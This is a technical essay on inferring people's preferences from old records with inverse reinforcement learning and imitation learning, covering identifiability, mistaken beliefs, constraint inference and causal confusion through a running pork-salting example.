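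Rolland and colleagues don't discuss what happens when such a variable comes under human control, but their result implies a problem for old records. Suppose one family values a frosty day at 3 and another at −3, and they agree about everything else. Their account books will be identical for a century. If each then acquires a machine that prevents frost, the first should leave it off and the second should turn it on, but the learner can't tell from the books which family is which. People who lived before air conditioning couldn't choose the temperature of their bedrooms in August, so a record of what they did there is not direct evidence of the temperature they would have chosen.

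A learner might also return a value without indicating that the data don't determine it. A rule that penalises large rewards, as Ng and Russell's does, would set the value of frost to zero, and a reader could mistake that for a finding that the family didn't mind the cold. But few things were entirely beyond people's influence. Someone who moved south, or paid more for a house in a sheltered valley, had some control over the weather they lived in and left some evidence of how they felt about it.

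### The same problem in economics

Economists met the underlying difficulty long before IRL existed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models' equations described how households and firms behaved, and modellers assumed that these equations would stay the same under a different policy. But people decide how much to spend or what wage to ask for partly based on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. For example, how much of a rise in income people spend depends on how long they expect it to last, so an estimate made when most rises lasted will be wrong once most are temporary.

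Lucas didn't deny that the models forecast well in the short run. He noticed that forecasters rarely used the data for 1929 to 1946 and kept re-estimating their equations. This was sensible if behaviour was drifting, but it meant that good forecasts were no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. A behavioural cloner has the same weakness, and Cao and colleagues cite Lucas's argument as a reason to look for the true reward rather than any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

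One response is structural estimation, in which economists estimate people's preferences and then calculate how they would behave under new conditions. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, applied it to Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher chose for every bus between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine (Fedor Iskhakov, course notes on the model). Rust guessed the costs Zurcher had in mind, solved for the best replacement policy under those costs, checked how well it matched the record, and adjusted the guess. Once the costs are estimated, an economist can calculate what Zurcher would do if engines became more expensive, even if their price never changed while he was being observed.

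This is essentially IRL. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that researchers in the two fields independently arrived at the same choice rule and closely related equations. They also explain when an economist can do without estimating preferences. If a tax has gone up and down often enough, a statistical summary of how people responded may predict how they will respond to the next change. Without such a history, or to judge whether a change would make people better off, the economist has to estimate what they want.

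Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under that tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Where a tax has hardly varied, assumptions about the form of people's preferences have to make up for the lack of variation. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward in the model of the firm was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the learner could recover all the weights exactly. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a wrong assumption about the form can bias the estimated rewards and invalidate conclusions about unobserved conditions.

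Changes in prices and rules can provide the variation instead. Economists call such a change a natural experiment when it alters people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their wishes. For example, when Parliament changed the threshold for the window tax, the spike in the window counts moved. Comparing the counts before and after the change largely separates the effect of the tax from people's taste in windows, which is not possible with counts from a single rule.

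### Trying the assumptions on old records

All of these methods assume that people wanted the same things in every setting. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person through changing surroundings, which suits an account book better than comparing strangers does. If the records come from different families, their wishes may vary with their circumstances. For example, families that love fresh meat may be more willing to settle where winters are cold, and a learner would then mistake a difference in taste for a response to the climate. The later window counts come from other counties, so they have a mild form of this problem.

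Two winters can't reveal a change in taste. If the family liked salt in the ordinary winter but had come to prefer fresh meat by the cold one, the two equations would still have a solution, but it would describe values the family never held, with salted pork worth about 11 more than spoiled and fresh pork about 16 more. A third winter provides a check. If half the unsalted pork spoiled that winter, a family with steady values of 6 for salted pork, 10 for fresh and 0 for spoiled should salt about 73% of its pigs. If it salted 95%, something in the model is wrong, though the learner can't tell whether the family's wishes changed or the historian misjudged one of the winters.

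Inference also requires knowing the dynamics in each setting. For the small larder, a test by Rolland and colleagues guarantees that the two winters determine the reward if the historian knows both spoilage rates to within about three percentage points. The test is stricter than necessary, because in this example the winters fail to determine the reward only if the two rates are equal. It is harder to establish what the family expected than what happened. The family had to decide in November, perhaps before anyone knew that the winter would be cold. If it salted its pig expecting ordinary weather, that is almost no evidence of its taste, but a learner given only how cold the winter turned out to be would assign an 89% probability to the family liking salt.

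The assumption that people choose near-optimally matters less. If they were equally careful in every setting, a wrong guess about how careful they were only rescales the inferred rewards. Habit is a more serious problem. A family that has salted its pork every November for thirty years may do so again in the cold winter without considering the alternative, and an observer would then mistake its habit for a love of salt.

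Settings have to differ a good deal to be informative, but people's wishes have to stay the same across them. These requirements conflict in historical records, because very different settings are usually far apart in time or place, where people's wishes are more likely to differ too. A kitchen in 1800 and one in 1950 differ greatly, for example, but different people cooked in them, and they may have wanted different things. The most useful records are accounts that the same households kept before and after a sudden change, such as a hard frost, a salt shortage or a new tax.

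## What can a learner do when the old circumstances were not recorded?

An account book may list what a household did with its pigs, but it seldom says how often unsalted meat went bad, because everyone who used the book knew that already. Suppose a learner knows only that a family salted 99.3% of its pigs, which means that salting was better than not salting by 5. If the family valued salted, fresh and spoiled pork at 6, 10 and 0, unsalted pork must have spoiled nine times in ten. If it valued them at 10, 6 and 0, unsalted pork need only have spoiled one time in six:

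$$6 - 0.1 \times 10 = 5, \qquad 10 - \tfrac{5}{6} \times 6 = 5.$$

Two families can leave the same record of eating salted meat even if one likes salt and has a cool larder, while the other prefers fresh meat but has a warm larder. A learner who doesn't know what their larders were like can try to work out the circumstances from the behaviour, look for evidence of them elsewhere, or find a way to act that doesn't depend on knowing them.

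### Estimating wishes and dynamics together

In 2016 Michael Herman and colleagues proposed estimating the reward function and the dynamics jointly, so that a single model has to explain both what people did and what happened next. In simplified form, the learner looks for the reward function $R$ and dynamics $T$ that maximise

$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; R, T) + \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

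The first term measures how well the model predicts the recorded actions, and the second measures how well it predicts their results. Because the dynamics appear in both terms, people's choices can help fill gaps in the record of results. Old records have many such gaps. If a family salts 149 of every 150 pigs, there are very few unsalted ones for a learner to check for spoilage. But the learner can infer something definite about spoilage from the family's choices only if it already knows a good deal about the family's tastes, as the example of the two families shows.

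The method also assumes that people knew the real dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that Herman and colleagues' framework allows for the demonstrator's own beliefs, but that their algorithm and experiments assume those beliefs are correct. A learner that made the same assumption about George Washington, and knew that bleeding made patients worse, would have to conclude that he wanted to get worse.

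### Learning what people believed

Reddy and colleagues instead treat many mistakes as good planning with a wrong picture of the world. A tennis player who hits the ball into the net may have chosen the right stroke for a ball that flew the way they expected. People follow the same exponential rule as before, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, but the values $Q$ now depend on the dynamics $T$ that they believe in:

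$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record what followed each action. That doesn't work for beliefs, because the record shows what happened and the learner needs to know what the person expected. The method therefore starts with tasks whose goals the learner already knows, and uses only the situations and the actions. It fits a separate set of values $Q_i$ for each task $i$, but one set of believed dynamics for all of them, by minimising

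$$-\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) + \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i \sum_{s,a} \Big[Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\big(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big)\Big]^2.$$

The first part is large when the values make the person's actions unlikely. The second is large when the values don't follow from the known goal and the believed dynamics, and $\rho$ sets how much that matters. After finding $T$, the learner runs ordinary IRL on tasks with unknown goals, using the believed dynamics in place of the real ones. Reddy and colleagues found that leaving the goals unknown from the start, though possible in principle, usually made the right beliefs too hard to learn.

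One known task is not enough to infer what a person believed their actions would do. If the learner has only watched somebody walk to the church, it can explain any step by supposing that the walker expected that step to lead straight there. A second task, such as walking to the mill, rules this out, because the same step from the same spot can't lead straight to both places. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the beliefs the learner could infer to outcomes that some available action could really produce. The learner could then infer that a person confused left with right, but not that they expected to fly.

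They tested this on a simulated person crossing a grid of 49 squares with the controls scrambled. The learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. The restriction helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square. In a further simulation, IRL that assumed the real dynamics failed to learn what the person wanted, while IRL with the learned beliefs succeeded. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint method did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The conditions were generous, with 1,000 demonstrations for each known task.

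Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player gave five demonstrations for each of nine flag positions, with the goal known each time. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics that best explained their play were those of a slower game. The researchers used this to build an assistant that didn't know where the player wanted to land. For each key press, it worked out where the craft would have gone next in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the real game. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a scale of 1 to 7 for whether the game had carried out their intended actions, their average rating was 2.75 without the assistant and 5.25 with it.

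The study is good evidence that people played as if the game were slower, but weaker evidence that they believed it was. Someone who knows exactly how fast the craft falls but can't react in time would play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues allow for a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The experiment with people also tested only the assistant, so the evidence that the method can recover unknown wishes comes from simulated people.

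To apply the method to old records, a learner needs acts whose purpose is beyond doubt, such as Washington's request to be bled. If the learner infers from this request that Washington believed in bleeding, it can interpret a householder's order to bleed a sick servant as care, though the order might otherwise seem cruel. But if every clear case concerns a sick person trying to get well, the learner has evidence from only one task, and could just as easily conclude that people expected any treatment to cure them. It also has to assume that the householder shared Washington's belief. The Lunar Lander assistant used beliefs learned from earlier players, and the researchers checked afterwards that each new player's own games led to the same result. That check would have failed for the Swedish doctors and peasants, because they disagreed about bleeding.

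A learner can infer wishes and mistaken beliefs together if it already knows nearly everything else. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears, with coloured lights as an unreliable clue. Food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 at each step, but the animal assumed 0.2, and it had similar misconceptions about the second box and the lights. From the animal's movements, the method recovered these assumptions and how much the animal disliked travelling and opening a box. It measured these dislikes against the value of food, which was fixed at 1. The method also started with a correct description of the task, missing only a handful of numbers, and historians rarely have one that complete.

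### Inferring what was forbidden

The missing circumstance may be a rule or a barrier. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a model of the world without the restriction, predict what people would have done in it, and look for popular options that nobody took. The probability of a course of events $\xi$ that the constraints $C$ allow is

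$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over everything still allowed. Forbidding something makes $Z$ smaller and so makes the remaining options more likely. The best explanation of the record is therefore the constraint that rules out as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without ruling out anything that people did.

Suppose villagers can reach the market in one hour through a landowner's park, two by road or five over a hill, and each hour of travel lowers a route's utility by 1. If all three routes were open, we would expect them to take the park on 72% of trips, the road on 27% and the hill on 1%. But all twenty recorded trips were by road. If the park was closed to them, the road's predicted share rises to 95%, which makes the record about a hundred billion times more likely. If the hill was closed too, the share rises to 100%.

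Taken to its limit, this reasoning would forbid everything nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the fit improves by less than a chosen threshold. With the threshold from their main tests, the learner would treat the park as closed and the hill as open. The first two constraints their procedure adds rule out at least 75% as much of the predicted behaviour as the best possible pair would. For any number of constraints, the figure is at least about 63% of what the best set of the same size would rule out.

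The method doesn't find bans on things that people wouldn't have done anyway, because such bans hardly affect the fit. It also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so one poacher in the park would prevent it from inferring the closure. It would also miss the window tax, because 4.3% of the early sample had ten windows. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement by learning limits that people keep to on average, such as a budget that some trips exceed and others undershoot.

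Both methods take people's wishes as given. In the village, the learner needs to know that people cared only about time. If they disliked the park as much as six hours of extra walking, they would also have taken the road on about 95% of trips, and the twenty trips would favour the ban over the dislike as an explanation by only 1.1 to 1. Gaurav and colleagues say that it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or both, and that for simplicity they take the reward as given. Most research on inferring constraints, a field called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, does the same.

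The difference matters when conditions change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a constraint holds however bad the alternatives become, while a penalty can be outweighed if they are bad enough. If landslides stretched the road and the hill path to ten hours, villagers who disliked crossing the park would cross it anyway, but villagers who were banned from it would not. If the landowner opened the gates, only the villagers who had been banned would start using the park. Engineers usually want to apply inferred constraints in new settings because they are safety rules, whereas someone working from old records often wants to identify the constraints in order to drop them.

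Scobee and Sastry's test with people suggests that a learner could first work out what people want from behaviour in known circumstances. They learned a reward function from people crossing an empty floor, then put an obstacle in the middle and recorded 16 volunteers walking to the same goal. The method inferred the obstacle in the centre, but also marked three open squares as blocked. A historian could similarly learn a community's tastes from a well-documented decade and use them to detect a restriction in a poorly documented one, provided the tastes had stayed the same.

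### Learning wishes and constraints at once

Some methods infer both the reward and the constraint, but they need another assumption in place of the known reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) uses IRL to learn one overall reward, then splits it into a task reward and a remainder. The researcher specifies which features the task reward may depend on. The method makes the task reward explain as much of the behaviour as it can and treats the remainder as the constraint.

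In one test by Jang and colleagues, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting the object tilt more than 15 degrees. The task reward could depend only on where the tray was and where it had to go, so any reason for keeping the object level had to go into the remainder. Across the simulated tasks, they report success rates in new situations up to 72% higher than the next best method's. The method works because someone decided beforehand that position was the goal and tilt was the restriction. In the kitchen example, a researcher who let the task reward depend only on what the family eats would classify a dislike of salting as an external constraint.

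Liu and colleagues describe two other approaches. Liu and Zhu assume that both the reward and the constraint are weighted sums of known features, because otherwise infinitely many combinations of the two would fit the behaviour. Lindner and colleagues use demonstrations from people who had different goals but obeyed the same constraints. Their method works without knowledge of the goals, but it allows only mixtures of what the demonstrators did and treats everything else as unsafe, so it would rule out refrigerators if the demonstrations came from nineteenth-century kitchens.

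### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour can't separate what they want from how they plan. They define a planner as a rule $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, including biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Whatever a learner then does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and for which the learner loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

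The table gives five explanations of a family that always salts its pork in the old kitchen.

| What the family wants | How it plans | What would serve it now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Salts whatever it wants | Anything |
| To salt pork | Does what it most wants at once | Salting |
| Not to salt pork | Does what it least wants at once | Leaving pork unsalted |
| Fresh pork, then salted, then spoiled | Plans well | Fresh pork |
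| Spoiled pork, then salted, then fresh | Plans for the worst result | Spoiled pork |

Most people would choose the fourth row. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the wishes. A short addition to any such program makes it produce the policy, by applying the planner to the wishes. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the first three rows, so those rows are never much more complicated than the simplest explanation. The fifth row is the fourth with two minus signs added, so its program is almost the same length.

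Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, so the theorem doesn't hold for every language. The proof covers languages that can express steps such as changing a sign in little code. Mindermann and Armstrong also suspect that the sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the first three, since it has to spell out exactly how and when people err. The theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, because if the explanations are equally simple, a learner already can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wanted fresh pork or spoiled pork.

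Observing the family in a cold winter helped when the learner knew how they planned, but it may not help here, because an arbitrary planner can do anything in any winter. The theorem holds even if the learner knows the whole policy and the real dynamics. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible planning, and that it can't get these from observation. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. All the methods above rely on some assumptions of this kind. For example, Reddy and colleagues assume that people plan well given their beliefs, and that the learner knows what people wanted in some tasks.

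### What archives can add

Outside evidence $E$ can enter the calculation alongside the recorded behaviour $D$. With wishes $R$ and circumstances $T$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R, T \mid D, E) \propto P(D \mid R, T)\, P(E \mid R, T)\, P(R)\, P(T).$$

If a historian has already weighed the evidence about the old circumstances, the learner can use the result as the prior when interpreting the behavioural records. A household inventory that lists no icebox lowers the probability that options requiring one were available, and a price list changes the estimate of what each option cost. A medical handbook is evidence about what people believed, though it is better evidence about the doctors who used it than about their patients.

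Evidence about circumstances may make the learner less sure of what people wanted. In the earlier example, a labeller who thought the old kitchen and today's kitchen equally likely concluded that there was a 0.66 probability that a family that salted its pork liked salt. If an inventory raises the probability of the old kitchen to 90%, that figure falls to 0.53, and at 99% it falls to 0.50. The inventory contains nothing about taste, but it lowers the chance that the family had a refrigerator, and the original conclusion depended on that chance.

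Laws can suggest which constraints people may have faced. Scobee and Sastry start by treating every constraint as equally likely, but mention that a modeller could limit the search to a library of plausible ones. A historian could build that library from statutes and by-laws, and give each constraint a probability based on how strictly it was enforced. It is hard to tell from the villagers' twenty trips alone whether they were banned from the park or strongly disliked it. A notice closing the park, dated a month before the first trip, would be strong evidence of a ban.

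Testimony can be direct evidence of what people wanted. Suppose a family that prefers fresh meat is four times as likely as one that prefers salted to complain about salt pork in a diary. A learner that starts at even odds should then be 80% confident, after reading such a complaint, that the family preferred fresh. The factor of four is invented, and a real one would have to come from somebody's judgement of what people put in diaries. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem still applies, since writing is behaviour too, so a learner that uses a diary has to assume that people who complain about something usually dislike it. That assumption is much easier to accept than most of the alternatives.

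### Acting without knowing

If the archive contains nothing useful, the learner may still have to do something with the next pig. It can use the approaches below without working out what the family wanted.

| Approach | With a pig and a refrigerator |
|---|---|
| Copy the act | Salts it |
| Match the outcome | Salts it, if the record distinguishes salted meat from fresh |
| Discard demonstrations that are no longer possible | Salts it, because salting is still possible |
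| Stop when the setting looks unfamiliar | Stops, if it has considered that a refrigerator might matter |

Copying works when little has changed. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, prove a limit on how far the same policy can drift. If no action's outcome probabilities have shifted by more than $\varepsilon$ in total, the share of time spent in any set of states changes by at most

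$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.9 and a shift of 5 percentage points, the limit is 45 percentage points. A shift above about 11 points pushes the limit past 100, where it guarantees nothing, and the refrigerator changed the chance of spoilage by 85 points. The limit also concerns only where the copied policy leads, so it would hold even for a policy that had become pointless. A copier may also have learned to respond to something that merely accompanied the old act, a mistake called causal confusion.

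Sometimes a designer knows which part of the behaviour came from the situation and can remove it. People who teach robots by remote control move them slowly, because the controls are awkward and give little sense of touch. A policy cloned from their demonstrations inherits the slowness, although nobody wanted it. SAIL, a system presented in 2025, runs such policies faster than the demonstrations, by up to 4 times in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots. It still slows down for complicated movements, where the operator's care served the task. Because a fast arm doesn't follow commands in the same way as a slow one, SAIL aims for motion targets that don't depend on the original controller. Its designers already knew that the operators would have preferred to go faster, so the learner didn't have to discover this.

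Matching outcomes, as the robust IRL of Viano and colleagues does, limits the loss when the dynamics have changed a little, but at best it gives the family its old results. In 2021, Zhangjie Cao, Yilun Hao and colleagues proposed another approach for robots that learn from robots with different bodies. Their method scores each demonstration by how closely the learner could follow it and gives low-scoring demonstrations little weight. It achieved higher rewards than earlier methods in four simulated environments and on a real robot. It suits cases where the old act has become impossible, such as a recipe that needs an ingredient nobody sells any more, but it doesn't detect when an act has become unnecessary. Salting pork is still just as feasible, so those demonstrations would keep their full weight.

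The remaining approach is to act only where the records make clear what to do. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) collect all the policies in some large class that agree with every old demonstration. They choose one to follow and a few others as validators. The learner follows the chosen policy as long as every validator would do the same, and stops at the first disagreement. In the kitchen example, "salt all pork" and "salt pork unless there is a refrigerator" fit the old records equally well, because no old kitchen had a refrigerator. In a modern kitchen they disagree, so the learner stops before salting the pork.

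A few validators are enough. Suppose we draw the demonstrator's true policy and nine validators at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the true policy is the first of the ten to disagree with the chosen policy is at most one in ten. A result from game theory extends this bound to a true policy that wasn't drawn at random, as long as the validators come from a suitably weighted pool. The number of validators needed depends on the error the user will accept, and doesn't grow with the length of the task or the number of policies in the class.

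For demonstrators who always do the same thing in the same situation, Goel and colleagues guarantee that the learner rarely stops in the old setting and, in the new one, does little worse than the demonstrator until it stops. Both errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, however much the dynamics have changed. With 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 records from each setting, their formulas guarantee with 95% confidence that the learner stops in at most 12% of old cases and that its extra loss in the new setting is at most 49% of the largest possible loss. With a million records from each, the figures are about 1% and 5%. For demonstrators who vary their behaviour, halving the error in the general guarantee can take 32 times as many demonstrations.

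The guarantee allows the learner to stop immediately every time in the new setting, which may be acceptable for a household robot that can ask its owner. A more serious problem for old records is that the method needs to observe the same demonstrator in the new setting, though it doesn't need to see the actions. Dashcam footage from a new city can show where good drivers go without showing how they steer, but there is no footage of a family from 1850 in a kitchen with a refrigerator. The family's great-grandchildren could stand in for it. Goel and colleagues extend their results to demonstrators who behave differently in the two settings, but the guarantees weaken as the difference grows, so the method would work best for families whose habits had hardly changed.

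## When does a learner mistake a passing circumstance for a reason?

A program that copies old behaviour can also learn to respond to something that did not influence that behaviour, an error called causal confusion. Suppose that families buy a sack of salt a few days before they salt a pig. A behavioural cloner trained on their account books could predict the salting almost perfectly from the purchase, even in account books it had never seen. In a modern household, it would salt pork only after somebody bought a sack of salt, even if the salt was for an icy path. The families' decision to salt a pig led to both the purchase and the salting, but the program treats the purchase as the reason for the salting.

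### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical programs learn to drive by copying a person. One gets a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other gets the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on. Since nobody is pressing the pedal, the light stays off, and the program doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

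De Haan and colleagues explain this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. What the driver saw and did a moment ago affects everything in the current image, including the light. Those earlier observations and actions also correlate with what the driver does now, because someone who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. The light therefore predicts braking, although no arrow runs from the light to the pedal. The recordings show $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, which is high. A driving program needs $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, how often the driver would brake if somebody else switched the light on. Switching it on would not change how often the driver brakes.

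Testing the program on more recordings doesn't reveal the fault, because the same person is driving in them and the light still predicts the pedal. The connection breaks only when the program's own actions determine whether the light is on.

More information can therefore make a copied policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a history of the car's recent positions and some without. Perplexity measures how badly a program predicts what the recorded driver does, so lower is better.

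| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Wang and colleagues didn't test why this happened, so the figures are consistent with causal confusion but don't prove it. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the program's input. In the video game Pong, this improved the program's predictions on new recordings but lowered its score when it played.

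### Would more data solve it?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, deny that these failures are about causes. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the program can see everything that influenced the demonstrator, so there is no hidden common cause. The recordings also include moments when the driver starts to brake before the light comes on. With unlimited recordings of every possible situation, a flexible enough program would learn from those moments to respond to the pedestrian.

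Spencer and colleagues instead blame limited data, models too simple to represent the demonstrator's policy, and feedback. For example, after a program brakes by mistake, its input shows that it has just braked, which makes it brake again. If the program errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded steps, its total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. If an expert corrects it in the situations its own actions lead to, this limit can fall to $T\varepsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the two limits are 10 and 0.1.

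This explanation is convincing for the brake light, but it offers little hope for learning from old records. Account books from before refrigerators can't cover every situation in a modern kitchen, however many survive. Spencer and colleagues also accept that copying can fail even with unlimited data if the demonstrator saw something the learner can't.

In a common form of this mistake, the copycat problem, a program learns to repeat the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The rule "do what you did a moment ago" predicts every action in the recording except one, but a car that follows it never moves. They trained programs to imitate a demonstrator on six simulated robots, and in every case the program's actions were easier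 to predict from its earlier actions than the demonstrator's were from theirs. The more repetitive programs tended to perform worse, and some never started moving.

The same thing could happen with a household's accounts. If a family salts its pork for thirty winters, buys a refrigerator and doesn't salt for the next thirty, "do the same as last year" is right in 58 of 59 cases. In a household that had just bought a refrigerator, a program that had learned this rule would keep salting pork every winter.

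Wen and colleagues train a second network to work out the previous action from the first network's internal summary of its input, while the first learns to prevent this. The previous action helps predict the next one, so hiding every trace of it would do harm. The second network therefore also receives the next action, and the first has to hide only what the next action doesn't already reveal. This method improved performance significantly and needs only the recorded demonstrations, which is an advantage with old records. But researchers have to know beforehand that the previous action is the misleading input, and in an account book the misleading input could be any of hundreds of entries.

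### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues' own remedy doesn't require that knowledge. It starts by training a policy for every set of inputs that might contain the real causes. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ such sets, and for Pong, where they reduced each picture to 30 numbers, that makes more than a billion. They therefore train one network to act as all of these policies:

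$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G).$$

$G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs count as causes, and $X \odot G$ sets all the others to zero. The network receives a different random $G$ each time during training, so it learns to act on any subset of the inputs.

De Haan and colleagues then offer two ways to find out which $G$ is right. In the first, they collect situations by running a mixture of the policies, pick those where the policies disagree most, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. In the pork example, a useful question would be whether to salt the pork when somebody has bought salt for another purpose. In the second, they let the policies act and record the total reward of each complete run. Inputs that appear in successful policies gain weight. Each input has a single weight, so they don't need to try every combination of inputs.

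With trial runs, the learner identified the correct causes in two simple control tasks after a few dozen attempts. In Pong and another video game, trial runs raised its score to match a program that had never seen the misleading input. Asking the demonstrator helped in the control tasks and took far fewer questions than an earlier method, but it didn't work in the video games. All of these tasks were simplified, and the researchers had added the misleading input.

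Neither approach suits old records. Nobody can ask a cook from 1850 what she would have done if the salt had been for the path. Trial runs need a score for how well each result met the demonstrator's wishes, but those wishes are what the learner was supposed to find out. A family today could rate the dinners, but its ratings would reflect its own tastes.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, choose the state in which each demonstration begins, then hide from the learner any inputs that statistical tests show can't have influenced the demonstrator. The method uses neither questions nor scores, but it still requires new demonstrations from the same demonstrator.

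### A circumstance that never varied

In the salt example, a careful analyst might find a few families who bought salt and didn't use it on pork. If a circumstance was the same in every record, there are no exceptions to find. Suppose a cloner predicts salting from two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is 1 when there is pork to store, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 when there is pork to store and no refrigerator:

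$$\text{salting} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

In every record from before refrigerators, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit the data equally well. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the two rules from the earlier example, "salt all pork" and "salt pork unless there is a refrigerator". A common way to break the tie is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are one half each. With these weights, the cloner predicts 0.5 for pork in a kitchen with a refrigerator, and that figure comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

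Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, give the general version for linear models. Let the matrix $X$ hold the inputs from all the demonstrations and let $W$ be the correct weights. If some other set of weights $V$ cancels out in every demonstration, so that $XV = 0$, then

$$X(W + V) = XW,$$

and the wrong weights $W + V$ fit the data perfectly. Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. It may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl, and further demonstrations with the bowl in the same place won't correct it.

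Programs can pick up the wrong goal in the same way. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin the player must collect is always on the right. Programs that learn by playing it can learn to run to the right whether or not the coin is there.

Researchers may be able to correct the mistake if the circumstance varied even a little. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with one background colour, so the robot could learn to choose its movement by colour instead. The researchers identified the demonstrations that were causing failures and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded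 in 84% of tests. This method works only if some demonstrations pair a movement with its less common colour.

An IRL system that knows the family's tastes can still plan for a refrigerator, because anyone can measure how long pork keeps in one. It couldn't do this for a circumstance that affected the tastes themselves.

### What the demonstrator saw and the learner doesn't

The family could feel how cold the larder was, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose half of all winters are ordinary and half are as cold as the hard winter in the earlier example. For the family that likes fresh pork, salting is always worth 6, while leaving a pig unsalted is worth 1 in an ordinary winter and 8 in a cold one. By salting only in ordinary winters, the family gets an average of 7. A cloner that has only the account book learns to salt half the pigs at random, which yields

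$$\frac{6 + 1 + 6 + 8}{4} = 5.25.$$

Salting every pig would yield 6. The cloner salts pigs at exactly the family's rate, but does worse than if it had ignored the cold winters.

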